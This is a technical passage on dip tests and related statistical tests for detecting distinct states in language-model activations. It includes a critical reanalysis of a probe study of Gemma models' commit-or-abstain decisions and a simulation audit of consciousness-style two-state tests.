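where N is the number of cases, |Cᵢ| is the size of cluster i and p is the differentiable p-value. The search starts from the log d most promising original features and the same number of principal components, where d is the number of dimensions. For activations with 5,376 entries, that would be about 18 starting directions. Bauer and colleagues average over all clusters because searching each one separately would find far too many groups, since almost any set of cases has "some degree of multimodality" along some direction. Averaging reduces this problem.

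Deep clustering trains a neural network to convert data into a smaller set of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for clusters there. DipDECK uses the dip test to decide which clusters in the embedding to merge. DipEncoder trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to increase the dip itself. It gives each pair of clusters a direction along which they should form separate peaks, so two peaks in that embedding mostly show that the training worked. A language model isn't trained this way, so good results with DipEncoder don't make clear peaks in its activations any more likely.

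Results from different embeddings are also hard to compare. Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, examine scores that measure how compact and well separated clusters are without using labels. They note that even two runs of the same algorithm can produce different embedding spaces. One network may score higher because its clusters are further apart, while another assigns more cases to the right cluster. They prove that such comparisons can remain unreliable with unlimited data, even if the score ranks results correctly within each embedding. Comparing dips between two layers or two language models could raise the same problem, because the larger dip may reflect how each network spreads out its activations rather than which one has more distinct behavioural modes.

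### The mud-pod test and the folding test

Kolyvakis and Likas criticise dip-means for lacking a firm mathematical basis. Their alternative, the mud-pod test, asks whether a whole cloud of points has a single peak:

1. Project the data onto a random space with fewer dimensions.
2. Pick one case as an observer and calculate its Mahalanobis distance to every other case. This distance takes account of how much the data vary in each direction and how the dimensions are correlated.
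3. Raise the distances to a power α and run the dip test on them.
4. Repeat with other projections and observers. The more often the test rejects, the stronger the evidence for several peaks.

The power α comes from a definition of unimodality in many dimensions. A distribution centred on zero is α-unimodal if its points can be written as U^(1/α)·Z, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and Z is an independent random vector. Each point is then a draw of Z moved part of the way towards the centre. A larger α makes the requirement weaker.

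Kolyvakis and Likas claim to prove that distances from any observer keep this property. The proof has a gap because they assume that moving the observer away from the centre makes no difference. The earlier example, with half the numbers between 0 and 10 and the other half packed around 5, is a counterexample in one dimension with α = 1. The numbers have a single peak, but their distances from a case at 9 have two. The property does hold for an observer at the centre, so the choice of observers matters.

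A standard inequality that Kolyvakis and Likas cite implies that about 740 random pairs of projection and observer are enough to estimate the rejection rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The estimate describes this dataset, so more pairs cannot make up for too few cases.

The folding test, which Siffer and colleagues introduced in 2018, also works in several dimensions but doesn't use the dip. It folds the data at a chosen point and measures how much the variance falls. If two tight groups lie at −1 and 1, folding at 0 puts both at 1, and the variance drops from 1 to 0. Folding at the centre leaves a uniform distribution with 25% of its variance and a bell curve with about 36%.

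A large fall in variance therefore suggests two peaks, but Kolyvakis and Likas warn that the rule doesn't always hold. For example, three equally large, tight groups at −1, 0 and 1 keep a third of their variance when folded at 0. That is more than a uniform distribution keeps, so the test could mistake three clear peaks for a single peak.

### What "parameter-free" leaves out

All dip-based methods involve choices that can change the result, although Bauer and colleagues call the dip test parameter-free. Maurus calls SkinnyDip "practically parameter-free" but concedes that the methods in the dissertation, including SkinnyDip, have some parameters.

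| Method | What the user sets | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dip-means | Significance level, minimum share of split viewers, number of attempts at each split | Distance measure, use of k-means for splitting |
| UniDip and SkinnyDip | Significance level | Axes and their order, treatment of tails |
| SparseDip | Significance level, number of starting points to evaluate | Gradient search |
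| SCAMP | Significance level, minimum cluster size, a variance | Rule for choosing between overlapping clusters |
| Dip'n'Sub | Significance level | Starting directions, gradient search |
| Mud-pod | Significance level, α, number of dimensions, number of repetitions | Choice of observers |

SCAMP, the method by Greene and colleagues that splits data along their original coordinates, is the most open about this. Its users can also change the rule that chooses between overlapping clusters. The default rule favours symmetric clusters with little spread, so users who expect lopsided groups are supposed to replace it.

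Even the significance level varies between implementations. PyPI's *Python port of the UniDip clustering algorithm* uses 0.05 by default, and its instructions are to raise it to isolate more peaks. ClustPy, a Python library of clustering methods, uses 0.001 for dip-means. For 200 cases, lowering the level from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the critical dip from 0.037 to about 0.05. The smallest group that could produce a significant dip then rises from about 7% of the cases to about 10%.

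Kalogeratos and Likas set the significance level to 0. With exact p-values, this would rule out any split, but they estimated p-values from 1,000 simulated samples. A viewer therefore counted as a split viewer if its dip exceeded all 1,000 simulated dips, which amounts to a level of about 0.001. The number of simulated samples determined the effective significance level as well as the computing time, and using 10,000 would have made the test about ten times stricter.

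A fixed minimum share of split viewers also requires fewer of them in a smaller cluster. At 1%, a cluster of 5,000 cases needs 50 split viewers, but a cluster of 100 or fewer needs only one. ClustPy's dip-means keeps the 1% threshold and lets the user cap the number of clusters. ClustPy's version of SkinnyDip adds settings for tails, outliers and differences in cluster size.

Kalogeratos and Likas fixed all of these values in advance, which is good practice because it prevents tuning them to match the known groups. But this doesn't show that the same values suit other data.

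### From benchmarks to activations

The benchmarks show that dip-based clustering can find groups of many shapes without needing the number of groups as an input. Activations differ from the benchmark data in several ways, and the difference in the number of dimensions may be the most serious for distance-based methods.

Suppose that two equal groups lie δ standard deviations apart in d dimensions, with independent noise of variance 1 in each. The squared distance from a typical viewer to another member of its own group is about 2d, and to a member of the other group about 2d + δ². Both scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of roughly √(6d). On the scale of squared distances, the two groups are therefore separated by only

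δ² / √(6d)

A point's distances to the two groups must differ by more than about 2 standard deviations before the distribution of its distances shows two peaks. In 32 dimensions, the largest number in the artificial benchmarks, this happens when the group centres are about 5.3 standard deviations apart. In 5,376 dimensions they must be about 19 apart. Dip-means needs only 1% of points to show two peaks, but even for the best-placed 1% the centres must be about 17 apart. Dip-means would therefore probably leave two groups 10 standard deviations apart as one cluster, although they would be clearly separate along the right direction. The problem is less severe for real activations, whose effective number of dimensions is usually lower.

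Random projections don't solve this. Kolyvakis and Likas rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which limits how much a random projection changes the distances between points. For 2,000 cases, about 240 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within 50% of its original value. But with a separation of 10, squared distances within a group and between groups differ by less than 1%. Guaranteeing that accuracy would take more than 600,000 dimensions, over 100 times as many as the activations have.

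The benchmark groups are also further apart than many behavioural modes are likely to be. Dip-means reached an ARI of at least 0.99 in every setting of Kalogeratos and Likas's artificial data, although they describe the separation as low. Two equal bell-shaped groups must be about 5.6 standard deviations apart for even the best possible dividing line to reach that score. Kumaran's probe achieved an AUROC of 0.94, which corresponds to a separation of 2.2 standard deviations and a best possible ARI of about 0.53. Group sizes also matter, and the artificial clusters all had 200 points, whereas Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions.

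Almost all of these datasets contain groups by design, so they mostly test whether a method finds the right groups, and rarely whether it can recognise that there are none. *To Cluster, or Not to Cluster* (Adolfsson, Ackerman and Brownstein, 2016) treats whether groups exist as a separate question that researchers should answer before clustering. Kalogeratos and Likas include two examples with a single group, a t-distribution and an evenly filled rectangle. Dip-means correctly kept each as one cluster, while g-means split the first into ten and the second into two. This is encouraging, but both examples are two-dimensional and have simple shapes, unlike smoothly varying confidence on an uneven mix of easy and hard questions.

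## Simulations in which the number of states is known

To find out how often a test reports two states when there is only one, researchers can simulate data from a process they have chosen. The simulations closest to language models come from *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, by Pieter van Rooyen of Stellenbosch University, first published in September 2026. Van Rooyen wanted to apply Sergent and colleagues' two-state test, which they had used on human brain recordings, to a language model, and first measured how often the transferred test would be wrong.

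### A simulated experiment with clues

In the planned experiment, a language model reads texts that contain clues about an unnamed concept, such as an animal. Each text has eight short statements. Between zero and eight of them are clues, which are true statements about the concept, and the rest are about other concepts. The number of clues is the dose, which corresponds to the sound level in the human test. A linear decoder, trained to tell texts with eight clues from texts with none, then reduces the activation at one layer to a single number.

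A language model with fixed weights produces the same activation each time it reads the same text, whereas a brain responds a little differently each time it hears the same sound. All the variation at a given dose therefore comes from the texts, which differ in their clues, clue positions, filler statements and surrounding frame. With 64 concepts, seven doses, six frames and four texts for each combination, a dataset has 10,752 numbers. Van Rooyen simulated these numbers directly, without running a language model or a decoder.

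The simulated data follow the same graded and two-state accounts as the human test, with clues in place of sound levels. The simulations covered twelve graded settings with 1,000 datasets each and twelve two-state settings with 50 datasets each. In some graded settings, the concepts differed in their thresholds (the number of clues at which the average is halfway up) or their scales (how widely the numbers scatter). In others, the single hump was lopsided.

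Van Rooyen compared four methods:

- The dip test looked at the numbers for two, three and four clues separately, with the significance level divided by three.
- The mixture test fitted one bell curve and then two at the same doses. It reported two states if the BIC for two was better by more than 10 at any of them.
- The human test's graded and two-state models competed to predict concepts that had played no part in the fitting.
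- A tailored procedure ran the same competition with more flexible versions of both models, whose concepts could differ in threshold, for example. Like the human models, it reported two states only if a 95% interval for the average difference in predictive score lay entirely on the two-state side.

| Method | Two states reported in 12,000 graded datasets | Two states reported in 600 two-state datasets |
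|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 0 | 18 |
| Mixture BIC | 5,577 | 412 |
| Human test's models, unchanged | 989 | not reported |
| Tailored procedure | 0 | 599 |

The counts give a rough measure of how strongly each result supports two states. BIC chose two components in 69% of the two-state datasets and 46% of the graded ones, so that choice favours two states by only about 1.5 to 1. The dip test rejected a single peak in 3% of the two-state datasets and in none of the graded ones. Zero out of 12,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.025%, so a rejection favours two states by at least 120 to 1. A non-rejection is almost no evidence either way, because it occurred in 97% of the two-state datasets and all of the graded ones. These ratios apply only to this mix of settings.

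### How a continuum imitates two states

The mixture test made all its errors in six graded settings in which the concepts differed or the data were lopsided. In those six settings, it found two components 93% of the time.

Differences in threshold between concepts can split the results into high and low groups, even when the response to each concept rises smoothly. Suppose a model needs two clues to recognise a cat and six to recognise an otter. At four clues, texts about cats give high numbers and texts about otters give low ones. If thresholds vary enough, most concepts are near the top or bottom of their curves at a medium dose, just as σ pushes a wide bell curve of raw scores towards 0 and 1. The human test's models use the same threshold for every concept, so they can only fit the split as two states. In the setting with the widest spread of thresholds, the test's result was two states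 in 651 of 1,000 datasets and inconclusive in the other 349.

If some concepts scatter narrowly and others widely, the pooled numbers have a tall centre and long tails. Two bell curves with the same centre, one narrow and one wide, fit this shape much better than a single curve, so BIC selects two components even though there is only one peak. The human test's models made 337 errors in the setting with the widest spread of scales, and one in the next widest.

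The tailored procedure avoided these errors because its graded models could include such differences. A similar problem could arise with questions from several subject areas if a language model's confidence varies with difficulty differently in each. Anyone who fits a mixture to pooled projections would need to allow for that, or fit each subject separately.

### Why the dip test missed most of the two-state datasets

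The two states in these simulations probably overlapped too much for the dip test to detect them. Van Rooyen set the strength of each two-state setting by how much better a two-state model would predict each number than a graded model would. The three levels were 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 nats (units of log-probability) per trial. For two equally large bell curves compared with the best single one, 0.01 nats corresponds to a separation of about 2 standard deviations, and 0.03 to about 2.5. The separations in the simulations may have been somewhat larger at intermediate doses, because the stated advantage is averaged over all doses.

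Each dose has 1,536 numbers. If the dip test used all of them, the critical dip at a third of the 5% level was about 0.015, which two equal groups reach only when they are nearly 3 standard deviations apart. The mixture test can detect much smaller separations. Two bell curves with their own spreads need three more parameters than one, which adds a BIC penalty of 3·log(1,536), or about 22 points. With the extra margin of 10, the second component has to raise the log-likelihood by 16 nats, or 0.0104 per number. Two equal groups meet this threshold when they are about 2 standard deviations apart, where their density is only just starting to have two peaks. Unfortunately, skewed or long-tailed data also meet it if a second component improves the fit by that much.

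The tailored procedure had another advantage: it was given the concept and dose for each number. It could therefore use all 10,752 numbers to estimate how the high state becomes more common as clues are added. The dip test received three separate columns of numbers without labels.

### The simulated brain recordings

For the brain part of the audit, Van Rooyen fitted two-state models to recordings from 20 people and simulated new data from them, so the separation between states is known. At the strongest point of the response, the fitted states were about 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations apart. Groups with equal spread must be more than 2 standard deviations apart to form separate peaks, so most of these datasets had no second peak for the dip test to detect. In 50 of the 200 two-state datasets, halving the frequency of the high state doubled the separation to roughly 2.4 to 3 standard deviations,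 but the test still never rejected the hypothesis of a single peak.

BIC wrongly chose two components in 90 of 100 graded datasets in which the response had the same timing and strength on every trial, because the analysis pooled 20 people with different noise levels. Dividing each person's numbers by their spread on silent trials removed all of these errors, but it also reduced BIC's detections in the main two-state setting from 44 of 50 to none. Most of those 44 detections had therefore come from differences between people.

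The direct comparison that found two states in 49 of 50 of these datasets analysed 16 time windows together and allowed the timing and strength of the response to vary in both the graded and the two-state models. An early version assumed the same noise pattern for both models and wrongly reported two states in 6 of 19 graded datasets. The corrected version made no errors on data simulated from known graded processes. It reported two states in 12 of the 100 datasets that van Rooyen built by resampling the real recordings, but nobody knows whether those answers are right.

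The reanalysis also weakens the evidence for two states in the original human data. Van Rooyen reproduced the main pattern, but in the time windows where the effect was most stable, the two-state model predicted better than the graded one for only 12 to 14 of the 20 people. When both models allowed timing and strength to vary, the two-state model's average advantage was 0.0046 nats per trial, with a 95% interval from −0.0003 to 0.0094. Van Rooyen adds that thresholds probably vary within each person too, and that neither original model allows for this.

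### How far to trust the tailored procedure

The tailored procedure's near-perfect score of 0 errors and 599 detections came from simulations that were easy for it in several ways, most of which van Rooyen acknowledges. Every graded dataset came from a model that the procedure was fitting, so the audit doesn't show how it would perform on a graded process of some other shape. In the settings with different scales, the procedure's graded models could adapt to each concept's scale but its two-state models could not, which favoured the right answer. None of the 12,000 graded datasets came close to the decision boundary. The two-state datasets were so easy to detect that the results don't show how weak a signal the procedure could pick up.

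The intervals were also unreliable. A 95% interval should contain the procedure's own long-run average about 95% of the time. The intervals did so less than 90% of the time in six of the twelve graded settings, and only 21.6% of the time in the setting with the widest spread of scales. The decisions in these settings were still correct because the average was so far from zero, but a narrow interval could easily cause false reports of two states when the average is closer to zero. Van Rooyen concludes that nobody should use the procedure to confirm a result until a better interval is available.

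The simulation also generates decoder outputs instead of activations, so it cannot test whether the decoder's projection hides two states or creates them. The decoder is trained on the two extreme doses, much as a probe for abstention is trained on committed and abstaining cases, and van Rooyen lists the effect of this as untested. No confirmatory data from a language model exist yet. In a trial run on one layer of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the procedure selected the graded account for 16 concepts, but van Rooyen used the run to check the software and doesn't treat it as evidence.

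The dip test's error-free results are easier to generalise because the test doesn't depend on a list of candidate models. But a continuum could still fail the test if thresholds varied widely and noise was low.

### Steepness as an alternative

Another proposed sign of separate states is an abrupt change in a model's average behaviour. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, trains a probe at every layer and plots its accuracy against depth. An S-shaped curve, fitted to the points, has a steepness β:

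accuracy = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(layer − midpoint)))

Rahbar interprets a high β as "ignition", the neuroscience term for a sudden all-or-none spread of information through the brain. Across 11 models and seven language tasks, β averaged 113.1 with the true labels and 11.8 with shuffled ones. It was 89% higher in ordinary transformers than in Mamba, a model family that doesn't use attention.

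The shuffled labels show that the index responds to a real effect, but the size of β is hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% of its range over 4.39/β layers, which is 0.04 layers at β = 113.1. Accuracy is only measured at whole layers, so a β of 50 and a β of 500 would describe nearly identical data.

A steep change in the average also does not imply that individual cases fall into two states. Probe accuracy can jump between two layers because every case moved a moderate distance past the decision boundary. Van Rooyen tested a version of the index that measures steepness against the number of clues instead of depth. The median β for each setting ranged from 0.68 to 1.67 in graded data and from 1.36 to 1.61 in two-state data, so a value of 1.5 would fit either account. Rahbar gives no cut-off, and none would separate these ranges.

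### Older comparisons of the dip test

Psychologists use two peaks in reaction times or hand movements to argue for two mental processes. In *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, Freeman and Dale (2012) simulated 1,760 combinations of separation, group size, skew and sample size, ten times each. They compared the dip test with the bimodality coefficient and with a mixture test based on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which usually penalises extra parameters less than BIC does.

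When there was only one group, the dip test never rejected unimodality. The bimodality coefficient was wrong 21% of the time according to the text and 14% according to a table, and AIC was wrong 81% of the time. AIC did so badly because Freeman and Dale created skew by raising the values to a power from 1 to 5. Four of these five powers turn a bell curve into something else, so a method that chose two components whenever a single bell curve fitted badly would be wrong 80% of the time. The design also causes false positives for the bimodality coefficient, because squaring a standard normal variable produces a single-peaked gamma distribution with a coefficient of 0.6, above the usual cut-off.

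When there were two groups, the dip test detected bimodality in 58% of cases (65% in the table), compared with about 95% for AIC. However, Freeman and Dale counted every mixture as bimodal, even when the groups were only 1 standard deviation apart. Of their 80 combinations of separation and group size without skew, 23 have only one peak by the formula for mixtures of two bell curves, so a perfect test for a second peak would detect bimodality in only 71% of them.

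They also tried the methods on an experiment in which they had created the second group. People classified faces as male or female by moving a mouse to one of two labels. In one study, the labels swapped places mid-movement on half of the trials, which forced people to change course. The dip test gave p < 0.0001 for the curvature of these 813 movements, and p = 0.12 for 940 movements from studies without swaps. AIC chose two components for both sets of movements.

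Adolfsson and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of 31 kinds of dataset, many of them with several dimensions. Along the first principal component, the dip test rejected unimodality for at most 0.3% of plain bell-shaped clusters, while Silverman's test rejected it for 5–6%, close to its nominal level. A single outlier barely affected the dip test but led Silverman's test to reject almost every time. The tests also disagreed on the lengths of 141 North American rivers, a few of which are very long. Silverman's test gave p = 0.02 and the dip test p = 0.99. Whether the longest rivers count as a separate group depends on the purpose of the analysis, and someone looking for rare behaviours in a language model might prefer Silverman's test because it is more sensitive to small groups.

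The dip test was less successful with three clusters of 50 points, whose centres were at least 5 standard deviations apart. It rejected a single peak in 80% of runs, compared with 97% for Silverman's test. This is partly because projecting onto the first principal component merged two of the clusters. Those two were side by side with the third above them, and the centres varied more vertically than horizontally, so the component ran roughly vertically. The projection left groups of 100 and 50 points about 5 standard deviations apart, with a dip of about 0.042, which is also the critical value for 150 cases.

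The dip test gave the wrong answer for some other shapes when the data were projected onto the first principal component. It never rejected unimodality for two parallel lines, because the component ran along the lines instead of across them. It rejected unimodality 91% of the time for a single ring of points, because a ring projected onto a line is densest at its two ends. A model that represented a quantity as a position on a circle could therefore show two peaks without having two states.

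Running the dip test on the distances between points solved both problems. It detected the parallel lines every time and rejected unimodality for the single ring in only 1% of runs. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (Adolfsson and colleagues, 2016) reported that this version detected clusters in at least 97.9% of clustered datasets and never found multiple clusters where there was only one. However, most of the clusters were well separated, and the data had at most 50 dimensions. Distances are far more informative there than in the thousands of dimensions of an activation.

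### The separation and sample size the test needs

In Freeman and Dale's simulations with 2,000 cases and no skew, the dip test began to reject unimodality at a separation of about 3 standard deviations for two equal groups, 4 when the smaller group had 25% of the cases, 5 when it had 10%, and 7 when it had 5%. The last two separations look too low, because the dip of the underlying distribution, calculated numerically, is about 0.009 for both, below the critical value of 0.012.

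They concluded that sample size had very little influence, and expected the same pattern with as few as 50 cases. But the critical dip for 50 cases is almost six times the one for 2,000, so sample size must matter when the groups are only just far enough apart to detect. Their simulations varied the distance between groups in steps of a whole standard deviation, so few settings fell in the range where sample size matters.

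The next table gives the dip for two bell curves with equal spread and the approximate number of cases at which the 5% critical value falls to that dip. The test will usually miss the two groups with far fewer cases than this and detect them with several times as many.

| Separation | Dip, equal groups | Cases needed | Dip, 16% in the smaller group | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.0045 | 15,000 | 0 (one peak) | – |
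| 3 | 0.016 | 1,000 | 0 (one peak) | – |
| 3.5 | 0.031 | 300 | 0.0016 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 125 | 0.006 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 50 | 0.016 | 1,100 |

The dip test is conservative, which is useful in the lower rows. If a behavioural mode is at least 4 or 5 standard deviations from the rest and not too rare, a few thousand prompts are enough to detect it, and differences between topics or a long tail are unlikely to cause a false alarm. An alarm threshold between two states needs about this much separation anyway, because at 3 standard deviations even the best threshold between two equal groups misclassifies about 7% of cases.

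Below a separation of about 3, the caution has little value, because the test would give the same result whether or not there were two states. Collecting more prompts helps with equal groups, but not when the mixture has only one peak. Researchers who expect states that close together need a method that compares graded and two-state models and uses what they know about each prompt, such as its topic and difficulty. The 989 errors made by the human test's models are a good reason to try such a method first on simulated continua, including some that its graded models don't describe exactly.

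## What has been observed in real language models

Nobody knows in advance how many states a real language model has, so observational studies compare the shape of its activations with its behaviour. The most direct evidence is Kumaran's dip test on projections from two Gemma models. Published dip tests on other language models' activations are hard to find. Most other claims about discrete structure are based on density plots, clustering or fixed thresholds.

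### The commit-or-abstain experiment

Kumaran used 2,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. Gemma 4 31B picked an option without reasoning first, rated its confidence in a separate call, and later output "A" to commit to its answer or "B" to abstain. It answered 57.8% of the questions correctly and abstained on 15.3%. Abstentions were almost as common after correct answers (14.1%) as after wrong ones (16.9%), so an internal difference between committing and abstaining would not mainly reflect whether the answer was right.

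Kumaran gave the model the question, the options and its previous answer again, and recorded the activation at the next token, which marks the end of the turn. The abstention instructions came only later. The model always chose its most probable output, so the question and answer contained all the information needed to predict its decision once those instructions followed. The experiment measured how much of that information a linear probe could read from one activation.

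At each layer, Kumaran trained a probe on four fifths of the trials and scored the remaining fifth, repeating this until every trial had been scored by a probe that was not trained on it. These scores reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38. A regression on the model's two stated confidence ratings and the probability it gave its answer reached only about 0.82. With activations from the last token of the question, the AUROC was 0.68. Kumaran concludes from this that the signal arises largely after the model has committed to an answer. But that token also comes before the answer options, so part of the gain may come from processing the options.

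Kumaran then projected all 2,000 activations onto the weight vector of the layer 38 probe. The dip statistic was 0.13 (p < 10⁻⁶), and a mixture of two bell curves fit better than a single one by 348 BIC points. The two components were 3.06 pooled standard deviations apart. They contained 84.3% and 15.7% of the trials, close to the shares on which the model committed (84.7%) and abstained (15.3%). The component means were within 0.02 standard deviations of the average projections for committed and abstaining trials.

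Gemma 3 27B abstained far more often, on 68.1% of the questions. At layer 32, where its probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, the dip was 0.051 (p < 10⁻⁶). The components were 2.19 pooled standard deviations apart and contained 32.8% and 67.2% of the trials.

### Whether the figures fit together

The table below compares the paper's dip values with its fitted mixtures. The paper does not make this comparison, so the calculations are new and use its published figures. The limit on the dip assumes only that the larger group has a single peak, while the other calculations assume both groups are normally distributed.

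| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials in the smaller component | 15.7% | 32.8% |
| Separation of the components | 3.06 | 2.19 |
| Separation needed for two peaks, equal spread | 3.11 | 2.64 |
| Reported dip | 0.13 | 0.051 |
| Largest dip possible with this smaller group | 0.079 | 0.164 |
| Dip of the fitted mixture, equal spread | 0 | 0 |
| Dip of the fitted mixture, one group twice as spread out | about 0.002 | at most 0.003 |
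| Separation implied by the out-of-fold AUROC | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The dip for Gemma 4 is too large for the mixture that Kumaran describes. Apart from sampling noise, a dip cannot exceed half the smaller group's share, so a dip of 0.13 requires a second group with about a quarter of the trials or more. Noise is not a plausible explanation. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a sample's distribution function is likely to differ from the true one. By this inequality, the chance of noise raising the dip from 0.079 to 0.13 in 2,000 trials is below 1 in 10,000. Even two equally large bell curves would have to be more than 8 standard deviations apart to produce a dip of 0.13, and their BIC advantage would then be around 3,000 points instead of 348.

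The other figures reported for Gemma 4 are consistent with each other but not with the dip. Two equally wide bell curves with the reported weights and separation should fit better than a single curve by roughly 300 BIC points on 2,000 trials, which is close to the reported 348. The dip could be a misprint or come from a different set of trials. The committed trials could also form several groups themselves, perhaps according to which of the four options the model chose. Kumaran balanced the options when constructing the steering directions, to keep option-specific activity out of them, but describes no such step for the peak test. Running the dip test separately for each chosen option would check whether grouping by option explains the dip.

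The mismatch undermines the formal rejection of a single peak in Gemma 4. It doesn't affect the probe's accuracy or the mixture fit, but the mixture fit cannot replace the dip test, because BIC can select two components even when the distribution has a single lopsided peak.

A smaller problem is that the separation of 3.06 falls just short of the 3.11 needed for two peaks when both groups are equally wide. If their widths differ, two peaks are possible. In either case, the dip of the fitted mixture would be far below 0.012, the critical value for 2,000 trials, so the test would usually not reject a single peak. This counts against Kumaran's description of the projection as strongly bimodal, but not against two states, because two groups can exist without producing two peaks.

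In Gemma 3, the dip of 0.051 is well within its limit, but it doesn't match the fitted mixture either. Two equally wide bell curves with these weights would have to be more than 5 standard deviations apart to produce it. The rejection of unimodality may still be correct, because real projections needn't consist of bell curves, but the fitted weights and separation would then describe the data poorly.

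Gemma 3's averages also suggest that the decision depends on more than which of two states the model is in. The fitted components have means of −2.67 and 1.31, while committed trials average −3.11 and abstaining trials average 1.45. If only the state mattered, each trial average would be a blend of the component means and so lie between them. Both lie outside that range, which suggests that within each component, trials further from the other component are more likely to have the outcome typical of their own, as they would on a sliding scale. A poorly fitting mixture could produce the same pattern, and so could a probe trained on the same trials it was used to project.

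### Whether the probe had seen the test trials

Kumaran does not say that the direction used for the dip test was fitted to trials other than those projected onto it. He describes the probe's predicted probabilities as out-of-fold, but not the projections used in the test. Five-fold cross-validation produces five weight vectors, yet he projects every trial onto a single one. If that vector was fitted to all 2,000 trials or averaged from the five, every trial helped to determine it. If it came from one fold, 1,600 trials did.

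When there are more dimensions than trials, such reuse would produce components whose sizes and means closely match the labels. Kumaran presents this match as the most striking evidence for two states.

Gemma 4's figures contain a hint that the analysis reused the probe's training trials. Its two components are 3.06 pooled standard deviations apart, which for two bell curves gives an AUROC of 0.985, but the probe achieved only 0.94 on unseen trials. The component means are also close to the class averages. If just 1% of abstentions fell in the committed component, the average for abstentions would shift by 0.03 standard deviations, more than the reported discrepancy of 0.02. Almost no abstentions can therefore be in the wrong component, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.94. Gemma 3's figures give no such hint, because its separation of 2.19 is close to the 2.3 implied by its out-of-fold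 AUROC.

The size of the gap between the two groups is in doubt, and a monitor would depend on that gap. With bell curves 3.06 apart, the threshold that makes the fewest errors overall would miss about 17% of abstentions. At a separation of 2.2, it would miss about 37%. The finding that a probe can predict abstention well before the model reads the abstention instructions is unaffected, because it comes from unseen trials.

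Kumaran could easily remove the uncertainty by projecting each trial onto the vector from the fold that left it out, running the dip test within each fold, and publishing the five histograms. The five vectors may have different offsets and scales, so pooling the projections could create or hide peaks, which testing within folds avoids.

### What the steering adds

To test whether confidence signals influence the decision, Kumaran also shifted Gemma 4's activations along directions derived from two measures of confidence. The measures were the model's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled using separate questions to match its actual accuracy. Each direction was the difference in mean activations between the most and least confident trials.

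The two directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40. Kumaran removed the part of each direction that lay along the other, which left 77% to 88% of its squared length. In Gemma 3 the similarity was about 0.80 at layer 32, so only 36% would have remained, and Kumaran did not attempt the experiment there.

The push changed the activation at the last token of the abstention prompt, at one layer at a time:

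h′ = h ± 0.12·‖h‖·w

Here w is the direction scaled to length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so the push was 12% as long as the activation. On 200 trials not used to construct the directions, pushing towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, and pushing towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount. Without a push, Gemma 4 abstains on only about 31 of 200 questions, which left little room for a reduction. A rate measured on 200 trials also has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which limited the power to detect a reduction. Pushing along the direction based on answer probability also changed the abstention rate.

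The steering result is good evidence that activity related to confidence influences the decision. It supports part of the control claim and doesn't depend on the disputed dip. However, the pushes followed the two confidence directions, not the decision probe's direction, which has the supposed peaks. They also used a single strength, the smallest that reliably changed behaviour. Kumaran compared them with no push, so a random push of equal length would be a useful further comparison.

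Steering could raise the abstention rate whether the model has two states or a continuous scale, so it doesn't favour one explanation over the other. A better test would apply pushes of many sizes and record whether later activations change gradually with the size of the push or settle at two levels, as in the interpolation experiments in *Activation plateaus*.

### Other recent uses of the dip test

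The readouts in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* are simulated to resemble those of a language model. Two other recent papers apply the dip test to real data, but not to a language model's activations.

*Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the dip test to model behaviour. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1 paraphrased texts to disguise who had written them, and the paper tests the disguise with two author-verification programs. For each user, it measures how much the paraphrasing reduced a program's performance, then runs the dip test on these reductions across users. A second peak would mean that the models disguise some people's writing much better than others'. This would reflect the mix of users, and the models could still process every text in the same way.

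*Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) is closer in method, because it projects data onto directions found by an algorithm and tests each projection. Two directions in a dataset labelled "alanine" had dips of 0.046 and 0.018, both with p-values near zero. The dip test did not reject the hypothesis of a single peak on a direction in another dataset, labelled "elderly" (p = 0.234), but Silverman's test did (p < 0.002).

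The paper attributes the failure to unequal group sizes, which is plausible because a small minority group strongly limits the size of the dip statistic. Its solution is to use the dip test for roughly symmetric projections and Silverman's test for lopsided ones. By that rule, a behaviour as rare as Gemma 4's abstentions would call for Silverman's test. But Silverman's test is also sensitive to stray cases in a long tail, so its rejection of a single peak is less convincing on a lopsided projection. Researchers who choose the test after seeing the histogram also get two chances to find a second peak. The paper reports both results when the choice is unclear, but doing so every time would be safer.

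### Clusters that follow the prompts

Several studies have found clear groups in a model's activations or internal scores that match the kinds of prompt in the dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart, with each type drawn from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate and the groups barely overlapped, but the probes had detected the format of the tasks. A dip test along a suitable direction might well have found separate peaks, and it would have been wrong to interpret them as modes of reasoning.

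The same problem can affect a study that starts from peaks in a distribution. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) scores how much the attention heads of a prompt classifier push towards a "benign" or "malicious" label. For harmless prompts that the model labelled correctly, the plotted scores had three peaks. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model reaches a "benign" decision through several internal regimes, and uses k-means to split the prompts into three clusters. One cluster contains long, structured prompts, another mostly medium-length instructions, and the third very short tasks such as translation.

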